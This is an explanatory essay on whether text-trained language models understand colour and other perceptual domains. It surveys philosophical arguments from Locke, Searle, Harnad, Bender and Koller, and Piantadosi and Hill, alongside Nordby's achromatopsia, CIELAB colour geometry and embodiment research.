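# Whether machines that learn about perception from symbols understand what they represent

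## What it means to represent, understand and experience a perceptual domain

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. A model trained only on text never receives any light, but it can produce correct statements about colour, such as that orange lies between red and yellow, or that a ripening banana changes colour because the green pigment chlorophyll breaks down and leaves the yellow pigments visible. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system understands colour. They disagree in the same way about every perceptual domain, meaning a range of things that people know mainly through one sense, such as pitches, textures or flavours. Colour is a convenient example because there is an international standard for measuring it, and because some people who have never seen it can describe what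 they know about it.

### From text to embeddings

A language model computes with numbers, so it must first convert text into numbers. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that stands for the token in all later calculations. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make that token more probable. The algorithm repeats this step over text that often runs to trillions of words.

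Theext "The tomatoes were green last week and now they are" continues with "red" far more often than "blue", because most text about tomatoes was written by people who have seen them. A model can only get such predictions right if its numbers for "tomato", "green" and "red" make that continuation likely. Words that appear in similar contexts also tend to end up with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, so "crimson" is close to "scarlet". "Orange" starts with the same embedding whether it refers to a fruit or a paint, but the model revises that embedding layer by layer using the neighbouring words, so the two meanings end up with different numbers. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

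The task a system was trained on does not completely describe what the system learned to do. Millière and Buckner therefore use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict words only predicts words, and so cannot know anything about colours. However, predicting the next word well does not by itself prove that a model understands anything.

A text-only model takes in only words. A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or other sensor data, and a robot policy turns sensor input and an instruction ("put the red block in the bowl") into a robot's movements. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that most multimodal systems have a language model at their core and convert images, audio and even robot actions into tokens for it to process.

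The leading models of 2026 are multimodal, but text-only models remain the cleanest test of what words alone can teach. When a multimodal model places orange between red and yellow, nobody can tell from the answer whether it learned this from captions or photographs. Even text-only models are an imperfect test, because their training text is full of what other people learned by seeing. Sighted people wrote nearly all of it, and it includes wavelength tables and the numerical codes that web designers use for screen colours.

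### Three questions in one

The question "Does it understand colour?" combines three questions: whether anything inside the system represents colours, whether the system can reason correctly about them, and whether it experiences them.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that philosophical theories largely agree an internal state must meet to be about something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. A model meets the first condition if a researcher can tell from its internal activity, while it processes a sentence about lemons, that lemons are yellow. It meets the second if altering just that part of the activity changes the model's answers about lemons to match. Most theories add that the state must be able to be wrong, which requires a function, something the state is supposed to track. A history of selection can supply the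 function, as evolution does for a frog's fly-detecting neurons, and a designer's intention may do so in an artificial system. Whether language models meet this further requirement is contested. Training plainly gives their internal states the function of tracking the word "yellow", but it is much less obvious that they also acquire the function of tracking the color.

A fruit-sorting machine shows how little is needed to represent colour. Its sensor responds differently to green and red tomatoes, and the response determines which gate opens. The designers built the sensor to track colour, and sorting a green tomato into the red bin counts as an error. By the usual criteria, then, the sensor's state is about colour, although the machine cannot reason about colour and presumably experiences nothing. A toddler staring at a red balloon does experience colour, but can reason about it hardly better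 than the machine can.

Symbols can also be correctly connected to each other without being about anything. In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Grimm imagines lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of an accurate history of the Comanches. A reader could see how the parts of the story fit together, but Grimm argues that the reader would understand nothing about the actual Comanches, since nothing links the book to them. A set of correctly connected colour words produced by lightning would raise the same doubt. Language models are in a better position than the swamp book, because people who saw colours wrote their training text. Whether that indirect link is enough is one form of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can stand for anything if a system explains them only through other symbols.

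The clearest example of someone who could reason about a perceptual domain without experiencing it is Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist with complete achromatopsia, who saw only black, white and shades of grey. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat* he reports a thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colour and of the receptors in the eye. He used colour names in conversation when he knew an object's colour, and he lectured on perception with slides of paintings. His colour words referred to colours as much as anyone else's do. Yet he wrote of his knowledge that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Two colleagues once spent a day testing whether he could guess the hue of a test light by any method he liked, and he did no better than chance.

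A language model can experience colour only if it can have experiences at all. Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some researchers think that consciousness depends on living, metabolising bodies. Others accept that a machine could be conscious but find that the usual language model design lacks features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain an internal state. Asking a model whether it experiences colour does not help much, because its training text contains many descriptions of what colours look like and it can imitate their style.

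### Operational understanding and experiential grasp

Epistemologists have asked what it takes to reason correctly about a subject, such as colour, rather than repeat true sentences about it. *Understanding* (Grimm, 2009) distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that someone knows the New York subway. They may mean that she is acquainted with the subway itself, that she knows many facts about its history and routes, which is possible without ever having seen it, or that she knows how it works and can tell how its parts depend on one another. Grimm associates understanding with this third kind of knowledge.

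Grimm's main example is a cup of coffee that spills when a woman's knee bumps a café table. Someone who was not there, but hears from a reliable witness that the bump caused the spill, knows the cause. That person may still be unable to say whether a harder bump would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no bump. Grimm concludes that understanding why the coffee spilled also requires what he calls grasping, the ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system would, or would not, change another. He connects this with the philosopher James Woodward's idea that understanding consists in being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

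A system has operational understanding of a perceptual domain to the extent that it can use information about the domain correctly to infer, predict, explain and answer new questions. For example, a ripe tomato would look very dark under a pure green lamp, because its skin reflects little green light. Other questions are whether the tomato would look the same under a red lamp as under a white one, and whether a colour-blind shopper could still pick it out. Someone who can work through such questions, including ones that no book answers, understands a good deal about colour.

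For example, when Nordby was a child, his teacher pinned up the alphabet with red vowels and black consonants, and he could see no difference between the two colours. One dark autumn morning, when the classroom lamps were on, the vowels looked darkish grey while the consonants still looked black. Nordby correctly concluded that the same colour can match different greys under different lights, and from then on he changed the light when he wanted to tell colours apart. He learned and used this relationship between colour and lighting without ever experiencing red.

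Memorised facts can pass for understanding. Nordby's sight was too poor for ordinary print, but at the age of five he nearly convinced his parents that he could read by following the lines of a picture book with his eyes while reciting it from memory. They found him out when he turned two pages at once and kept reciting. Later he memorised the colours of his own clothes so that people would stop quizzing him about them. Language models may also be relying on memory when they pass a test, because a question, or something close to it, may well have been in the training text. Millière and Buckner therefore treat success on a test as evidence of competence that further evidence can overturn. They recommend new questions and controlled conditions. Failure after a trivial change to a question suggests that the model had memorised the answer, though they add that failures can also mislead when something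 unrelated to the ability gets in the way.

Operational understanding requires less than Grimm's notion in some respects. Grimm holds that a person who understands something also takes what she grasps to be true. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, partly because their answers can change with the wording of a question, so the definition of operational understanding requires ability and correctness but not belief. Grimm also restricts his account to understanding the natural world and says little about understanding meanings. A model might thus work out correctly how a tomato looks under a green lamp while philosophers still disagree about what its word "green" means.

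The choice of definition affects the verdict. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. A text-only model can recognise a description of something red but not a red surface, because it has no visual input. By that standard it would grasp redness poorly at best, however well it answered questions about lamps and tomatoes. Nordby would also fare poorly, since for all his knowledge he could seldom recognise red without help from a lamp or a filter. That seems a reason to assess recognition and reasoning separately.

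Experiential grasp is knowing what it is like to perceive something, as a sighted person knows red. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, calls it phenomenal understanding and illustrates it with Mary, the imaginary scientist who studies colour in a black-and-white laboratory before she sees a red rose. On McSweeney's view, Mary understands redness in a new way when she sees the rose, even if she learns no new fact. Nordby and McSweeney both use "understand" for what experience provides, while Grimm uses it for an ability that Nordby plainly had. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model understands colour and both be right, because they are using the word in different senses.

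### Colour as a similarity structure

If a text-only model has operational understanding of colour, much of what it has learned is a similarity structure, the pattern of which items in a domain are close to which others. Green is closer to turquoise than to red, and red is closer to pink than to yellow. Three properties account for most of the pattern. Hue distinguishes red from green or blue, lightness runs from black to white, and saturation is how strong a colour is compared with a grey of the same lightness.

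In *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, Kawakita and colleagues matched one group's colours to another's using only the similarity relations among the colours, without labels. The matching succeeded between groups with typical colour vision but failed between those groups and colour-blind people. For people with typical colour vision, red's position in the overall pattern of similarities was enough to identify it. This doesn't establish that they all experience red the same way, and critics have challenged that conclusion.

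To compare a model's version of the pattern with the human one, researchers need numbers for the human one. The usual choice is CIELAB, a coordinate system that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced in 1976. The CIE's *Colorimetry* (2007) gives the reason: in the older systems, equal distances did not correspond to equally perceptible differences. CIELAB gives every colour three coordinates. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a\* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b\* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The perceived difference between two colours is then roughly the straight-line distance between their points:

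ΔE = √[(ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²]

With these coordinates the claim that orange lies between red and yellow becomes something that anyone can check. The table uses standard screen colours.

| Colour | L\* | a\* | b\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 53 | 80 | 67 |
| Orange | 75 | 24 | 79 |
| Yellow | 97 | −22 | 94 |
| Blue | 32 | 79 | −108 |

The distance from red to orange is about 61, and from orange to yellow about 53. The distance from red to yellow is 114, almost exactly the sum of the two, so orange sits very nearly on the straight line between red and yellow. Blue is about 199 from orange. A model that has learned the similarity structure should produce embeddings or similarity ratings that follow the same pattern.

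CIELAB describes the colour vision of an averaged human observer. Its distances only approximate perceived differences, and they are least reliable among the blues. Its coordinates also leave out how people sort colours into overlapping named categories, so that a shade can be partly blue and partly green. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) points out that none of the usual measures captures both these categories and the degree to which a shade belongs to each. A close match with CIELAB is therefore good evidence that a model represents the broad layout of colour, but weaker evidence about the fine detail.

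The layout someone knows can also differ from the layout they see. When Nordby sorted his toy blocks in daylight as a child, he usually put the red ones with the black and the green ones with the blue, because each pair looked alike to him. As a vision scientist, he knew all the dimensions of colour and knew that red and black lie far apart for other people, although he could see only one of those dimensions.

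Some researchers hold that understanding requires senses or a body, and that a system without them may have all these relations, yet the relations may not be about anything. Others hold that understanding consists of structure and use, so a system that has the relations and depends on them to get its answers right already understands colour. A third group holds that such a system understands colour, but incompletely, because it lacks the experience of colour, which Nordby also lacked and only seeing provides.

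## The case that understanding needs senses or a body

In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke described a studious blind man who had tried hard to understand visible things through his books and friends. The man boasted that he now understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that anyone who tries to learn a colour from words will do no better.

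Locke argued that a definition explains a word in other words, and since this cannot go on forever, some words must get their meaning in another way. He thought these were the names of what he called simple ideas, such as colours, sounds and tastes. A definition lists the parts of an idea, and the idea of red has no parts. Someone who had seen all the colours but never a rainbow could therefore learn what a rainbow is from a description of its shape, size and order of bands, but the same description, however exact, would never make a man born blind understand the word.

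So far this is an argument about experiential grasp, and few people would dispute it. Nordby said much the same about himself. It becomes an argument about understanding language only if we add, as Locke did, that a word stands for an idea in the speaker's mind. On this view, a blind man who says "scarlet" doesn't know what the word means, even if everything he says about scarlet is true. Few philosophers still hold Locke's theory of words, but many accept his conclusion for other reasons.

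### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known modern argument began as a criticism of a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about restaurant stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story did not say so. Some people concluded that it understood the story.

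In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so he follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, going only by their shapes. To the people outside, the symbols they pass in are questions, and the ones they get back are answers as good as a native speaker's. If they ask what colour a ripe tomato is, he hands out the character for red without knowing that the exchange was about food or colour.

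The target is a view that Searle calls strong AI, according to which a computer with the right program literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
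3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also concluded more generally that rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax) can never by themselves give the symbols meaning (semantics). In his view, the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he had of German. But he wrote that human beings are machines of a kind, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too. He denied only that having the right program could be enough.

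The most common objection is the systems reply, according to which the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no single neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know which character meant "hamburger".

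Several critics think this misses the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the people outside ask more personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "Where do you live?". The answers would not be Searle's and would not reflect his memories or beliefs. Any understanding produced by running the program would belong to someone or something other than the man who runs it, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against that understanding. Searle thought his opponents' only reason to believe in this second understander was that the answers were right, when the original question was whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

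Neither side's argument is conclusive. The man's failure to understand does not show that nothing he sets in motion understands, even if he memorises the rule book. Searle's critics have shown that a second understander is possible, but not that there is one. Searle does seem right that good answers do not settle the matter. A room that could handle new questions about tomatoes and lamps would have operational understanding of colour, but Searle thinks it would still lack intentionality, the property of being about something.

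Searle's confidence that understanding is missing rests on intuition, and the Churchlands gave a reason to distrust that intuition. They imagined someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of them, but the magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Searle's example of a man shuffling paper may be just as misleading about what computation can do.

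The robot reply matters more for colour. Its supporters agree that a computer in a closed room cannot know what a hamburger is, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms so that it can learn as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Searle replied that this gives up strong AI, since it admits that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the robot's legs, but he does not know this and is still matching shapes to shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises his verdict as the sensors supplying "just more Chinese".

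The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought Searle was wrong about the robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that one causal route from the world to the symbols, through a little man in the robot's head, was the wrong one. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right one was.

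Answering Searle by adding a camera does not defend text-only models, which have no camera. But people who believe that understanding requires senses cannot simply adopt Searle's argument, because if he is right about the robot, adding senses does not help. They have to explain what a sensory connection contributes beyond more symbols.

### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a system could have a meaning that does not depend on the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. To show the difficulty, he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

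He gave the example in two versions. A person who already speaks another language might learn Chinese this way by using what they know about the world and about how languages work, as code-breakers have done to decipher ancient scripts. Someone learning Chinese this way as a first language would have nothing to start from. The entry for "red" might refer to the colour of blood, and the entry for "blood" to a red liquid, so the learner would only ever get from words to other words.

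The argument allows some words to be learned without their own contact with the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that the regress stops once the learner knows enough of the words used in definitions, and it asks how large that starting vocabulary must be. It adds that knowing those first words almost certainly consists in being able to pick out the things they refer to through the senses and action.

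Harnad's remedy was to build symbols from the bottom up, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the stages. An object first produces a pattern on the sensory surfaces, and the system keeps an analogue copy of it, which Harnad called an iconic representation. The system can compare these copies to tell two things apart and judge how alike they are. It then learns which features reliably mark the members of a category and discards the rest, forming a categorical representation that lets it identify a thing as a member of that category. A name attached to such a category is an elementary symbol, and all other symbols can be made by combining elementary ones. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see.

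A machine could learn colour words in the same way. Its receptors would register patches of light, training would teach it to sort the patterns into categories such as red and yellow, and the words would name those categories. It could then learn "vermilion" from the description "a red that leans slightly towards orange". Locke described the same order of learning, in which simple ideas come through the senses and complex ones are composed from them. But Harnad required a capacity to sort and name things rather than Locke's idea in the mind, and a machine can have that capacity whether or not it experiences anything.

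This also gives Harnad an answer to Searle's objection that a camera's input is just "more Chinese". In Searle's robot, the camera's signals arrive as arbitrary marks, and the rules would work just as well with any others. In Harnad's system, the symbol "red" depends on a detector whose states vary with the light, and that variation shapes what the system does with the word. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad argued in 2012 that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

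The problem may not carry over to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed his argument at symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, whereas Searle meant his to cover neural networks as well. Language models are neural networks, and their embeddings are not arbitrary marks, since words with similar uses have similar numbers. In a text-only model, however, that similarity comes entirely from other words, with no input from a light detector. Like Harnad's first-language learner, the model also has no earlier language to translate into.

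The weakness of the dictionary comparison is that a dictionary gives only a sentence or two about each word, while the text that trains a model contains millions of people's reports of what they saw, did and got wrong. A learner might work out much more from such text than from a dictionary. Supporters of conceptual-role accounts, on which a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning, think this could be enough for understanding.

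### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, adapted the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish meaning from form, which is all that a model trained only on text receives. Form is the observable part of language, such as sounds, marks or bytes. Meaning is a relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, and that intention is usually about something outside language.

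In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and message each other over an undersea telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A writes. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

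At first A notices nothing, because much of the conversation is small talk and the octopus has seen plenty of that. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how it went. The octopus cannot build the catapult and does not know what rope or coconuts are, but it has seen B respond to earlier news and can pass as B with a reply like "Cool idea, great job!". Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on defending herself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus now fails, because useful advice requires knowing what "bear" and "stick" refer to, and the messages on the cable could not have taught it that.

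The octopus has senses and a body, and lacks only contact with the things that the islanders talk about. It is also a better stand-in for a language model than Searle in his Chinese room, because it learned from examples instead of being given a rule book.

Bender and Koller stipulate that the octopus receives only form, and they define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They argue that a learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation, so the octopus does not learn meaning, and a demanding enough conversation will reveal this. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) quotes them as saying that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

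The argument depends on the claim that the learner sees only one side, the words and not the things they stand for. This is clearly true of a single word, since nobody could work out from the string "red" which colour it names. It is much less clear for a whole language, because what people write depends on how the things they write about behave. If colour words are related to one another in the same pattern as the colours themselves, a learner who has that pattern also has some information about the colours.

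The prediction about the bear has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced fluent but useless text. Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender can fairly reply that people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only two islanders to listen to, and that the model would still fail in some stranger emergency. But if no such emergency turns up, no conversation could reveal that meaning is missing, and Bender and Koller would have to argue, as Searle did, that a system can give all the right answers without knowing what they are about.

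### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take a more radical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a sentence such as "Ripe tomatoes are red" means nothing when a language model produces it. They reason that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

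Their case for the first premise starts with ambiguity. A woman called Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone around her can see this and thinks she is talking about the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, although her words are true as everyone else understood them, so her intention must help to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to language in general, arguing that any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages and that something has to determine which one a speaker is using. For example, "boot" means a kind of shoe in Canadian English but can also mean the luggage compartment of a car in British English.

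They do not require speakers to think about conventions while talking. The intentions can be implicit, and an implicit intention is just a connection from an internal representation to what the speaker does. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and the one that leads her to speak determines what she means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying this to language models are mostly technical. Tokens often do not match the smallest meaningful parts of words. A model uses the same numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also process images or the building blocks of proteins, and nothing in it marks its input as language. It has learned to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare its output to a trail left by an ant in the sand that happens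 to look like an English sentence. Readers supply a meaning by treating the words as if a competent speaker had produced them. They can learn a lot that way, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no conflict between their conclusion and the usefulness of chatbots.

The best reply combines a point about reference with a point about how the models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves report the first point, which comes from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved it. So she has referred to Peano although she knows nothing true about him. She can do this because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Language models also pick up their words from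 people who use them to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history is enough to connect the models' words to those things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. They add that an ambiguous word requires a more specific intention, and that a model with a single set of numbers for "bat" cannot have such an intention.

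That last step does not fit how the models work. Only the starting embedding is the same for every "bat". The surrounding words then change the model's internal state, so by the time it predicts what comes next, its state for a bat in a cave differs from its state for a bat in a cricket match, and the difference affects what it writes. An implicit intention need only be a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so these states are at least candidates for implicit intentions. One can still object that they represent only which words appear with "bat", and not bats themselves. This objection is the grounding problem, which the argument about intentions does not make any easier or harder to solve.

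Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, and that the output of language models may inherit its meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, because it preserves a text that Carson wrote, but not about the models. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistics as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same settings and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that it cannot be sensitive to what the words mean. But a photocopier would also make identical copies in both communities, and its copies would be meaningful in both. The relevant difference is that a model writes sentences that nobody has written before.

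Even if the photocopier comparison succeeded completely, it would not show that language models understand anything. A photocopier that copies *Silent Spring* does not understand the book. Similarly, a model's sentences about colour could be true and meaningful in English even if the model had no idea of colour.

### Seeing as something a body does

A different tradition starts from movement. In *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that seeing is a way of exploring the world rather than a picture that forms in the head. On their theory, to see something is to explore it with practical mastery of vision's sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. Walking towards a wall makes its image grow, turning the eyes to the left slides the image to the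 right, and closing them removes it. Hearing has different rules. Closing the eyes does not affect sounds, but turning the head changes how they reach each ear.

Colour has its own rules. When someone tilts a red card, the light it reflects changes in a characteristic way as more light reaches it from the window or the lamp. When they look slightly to one side of it, the eye's response also changes, because the edge of the retina samples colour differently from the centre. O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing the card as red consists in being attuned to changes like these. Nordby used one such rule when he changed the light to tell two colours apart.

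A text-only model can read about all these rules and state them correctly. But it has no eyes to turn and no card to tilt, so it has never mastered them in practice. It can only produce words and receive more words in response. If O'Regan and Noë are right, the model lacks the skill that seeing red consists in, as well as any sensation of red that might accompany its knowledge.

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment on movement and vision in 1963. They kept most of their ten pairs of kittens in the dark until the kittens were old enough to walk in the apparatus, at about eight to twelve weeks. Each pair then spent three hours a day in the apparatus, a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. Its partner sat in a small basket, called a gondola, which a mechanical linkage moved to match the walking kitten's movements. Both kittens saw much the same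 thing, but only the walking kitten changed what it saw with its own steps.

The walking kittens developed normal reactions. They stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over what looks like a drop. The gondola kittens did none of these things, and were as likely to step onto the deep side of the cliff as the shallow side. After about two days of running free in a lit room, they behaved normally too.

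The kitten experiment is good evidence that passive exposure to images is a poor way to learn to guide a body by sight, but weaker evidence about understanding. Nobody tested whether the carried kittens could tell the stripes from the background, let alone form a concept of them, and their quick recovery suggests that they mainly lacked practice. The psychologist Richard Walk later argued that attention might explain the result, since a kitten that never has to watch where it is going has little reason to look.

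In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language carries only a small part of what people know. Speakers leave out whatever their listeners already know from living in the same world, and much human knowledge consists of images and skills that nobody puts into words. Chalmers quotes them as saying that language models have "no stable body or abiding world", and so the models' common sense is only "skin deep".

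Browning and LeCun, unlike Searle, grant that the models understand something, but they argue that it is very little, which makes their claim easier to test. People seldom write down that a tomato stays the same colour when carried from the kitchen into the garden. If text omits most such facts, a text-only model should get many of them wrong. If people mention them often enough in passing, or a model can infer them from what people do mention, then text conveys more than Browning and LeCun suppose.

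### Do human concepts depend on the senses?

The arguments so far about language models have all taken human beings as the example of a creature that understands, so it matters how human concepts work. Chalmers, a philosopher who rejects the view that thinking requires senses, distinguishes the claim that some concepts consist partly of sensory representations from the claim that all concepts do. Most researchers accept the first for a concept like red. The second is far more doubtful, because it would have to include concepts like the number two. Chalmers argues that a being without any senses could still do arithmetic. This counts against the claim that thought in general requires senses, but it does not support the idea that such a being could fully grasp colour, and Chalmers does not think it could.

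When people think about kicking a ball or about the shape of a table, their brains often reuse some of the processes that control kicking or seeing, which researchers call simulation. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) reviews the evidence with three possibilities in mind: that concepts are impossible without simulation, that simulation is not strictly necessary but helps when it is available, and that it is a side effect that contributes nothing to understanding.

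Much of the evidence cited for simulation fits both visual and non-visual explanations. In one well-known type of experiment, participants read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky and then decide whether a picture shows something from the sentence. They are faster when the eagle in the picture has its wings spread. They may have visualised a flying eagle, but Ostarek and Bottini point out that non-visual knowledge that flying eagles spread their wings would speed them up just as much.

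Experiments that interfere with the senses are more informative. Meaningless visual patterns, which keep the visual system busy without bringing any concept to mind, make people worse at judging whether a table is round but not at judging whether it is furniture. In another experiment, 205 people sorted words into living and non-living things, and a visual task with nonsense shapes disrupted their answers more for things they had more visual experience of. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that people rely partly on vision when they think about how things look.

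The evidence about movement is less consistent. Magnetic pulses to the motor areas of the brain have slowed people's responses to action verbs in some studies, sped them up in others and made no difference in still others. Many studies found that people with Parkinson's disease have particular trouble with action words, but one with more carefully matched sentences did not. People born without hands understand and remember hand actions about as well as anyone else, although one study found they had more difficulty keeping these actions in short-term memory.

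Ostarek and Bottini rule out the claim that concepts require simulation, mainly because some people born blind know a good deal about how colours relate to one another. They also consider whether such people might substitute another sense, as Locke's blind man did with the sound of a trumpet, but find that brain scans suggest otherwise.

The finding is evidence against the view that a person cannot think about red without reactivating some experience of seeing it. It is less of a problem for Harnad, because a blind person has many words grounded in touch, hearing and movement and can use them to learn the rest, whereas a text-only model has no grounded words. Studies of people cannot show what happens when someone has no grounded words. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lived from birth without any working sense, including the sense of their own body, and he thinks such a person would very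 probably never learn to think. If so, the reason may be the way human brains develop, and a language model does not develop that way.

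## The case that understanding lies in structure and use

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, the way it relates to the other concepts that a person or system uses. On this view, a text-only model's words can have meaning even though the model has never learned a word through a sense. Whether the model understands colour would then depend mainly on whether its internal states are related as colours are, and whether it relies on those relations.

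### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus argument assumes that a word's meaning comes from the thing it refers to. But many meaningful terms refer to nothing. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although nobody has made one, and "perpetual motion machine", although nobody could. Even when a term refers to a physical object, the object may matter less to its meaning than it seems, since a treaty, for example, stays in force after the paper it is written on burns.

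Their main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. People can recognize all of these as stamps without having considered them beforehand, because each is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept of a stamp depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. When credit cards appeared, people could understand that a card could pay for a stamp without needing a new definition of "stamp".

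The equation f = ma doesn't define force, mass or acceleration, and most people who use it can say little about what mass ultimately is. They still understand the equation, because they know how each quantity varies with the other two.

"Red" has a role of this kind too. Nothing is red and green all over, red paint mixed with white gives pink, and a tomato that has turned red is ready to eat. On this account, a model whose internal states preserve enough of these connections has much of the concept of red. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks the part of a concept that concerns how things look. They think that this part, like reference, enriches many concepts but isn't necessary for every concept. People had a meaningful concept of water long before chemists found that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched it by connecting it to hydrogen and oxygen. Adding a camera would enrich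 a model's concept of red similarly.

A model can learn conceptual roles from text because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

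If they are right, nobody can tell what "red" means to a model from its design or training data alone, because neither shows how the model's internal states relate to one another. Researchers have to examine the states themselves, which is an advantage over arguing from thought experiments about rooms and octopuses. But this approach depends entirely on relations, and according to an old argument, relations alone establish very little.

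### Newman's objection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, not its qualities. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people's descriptions.

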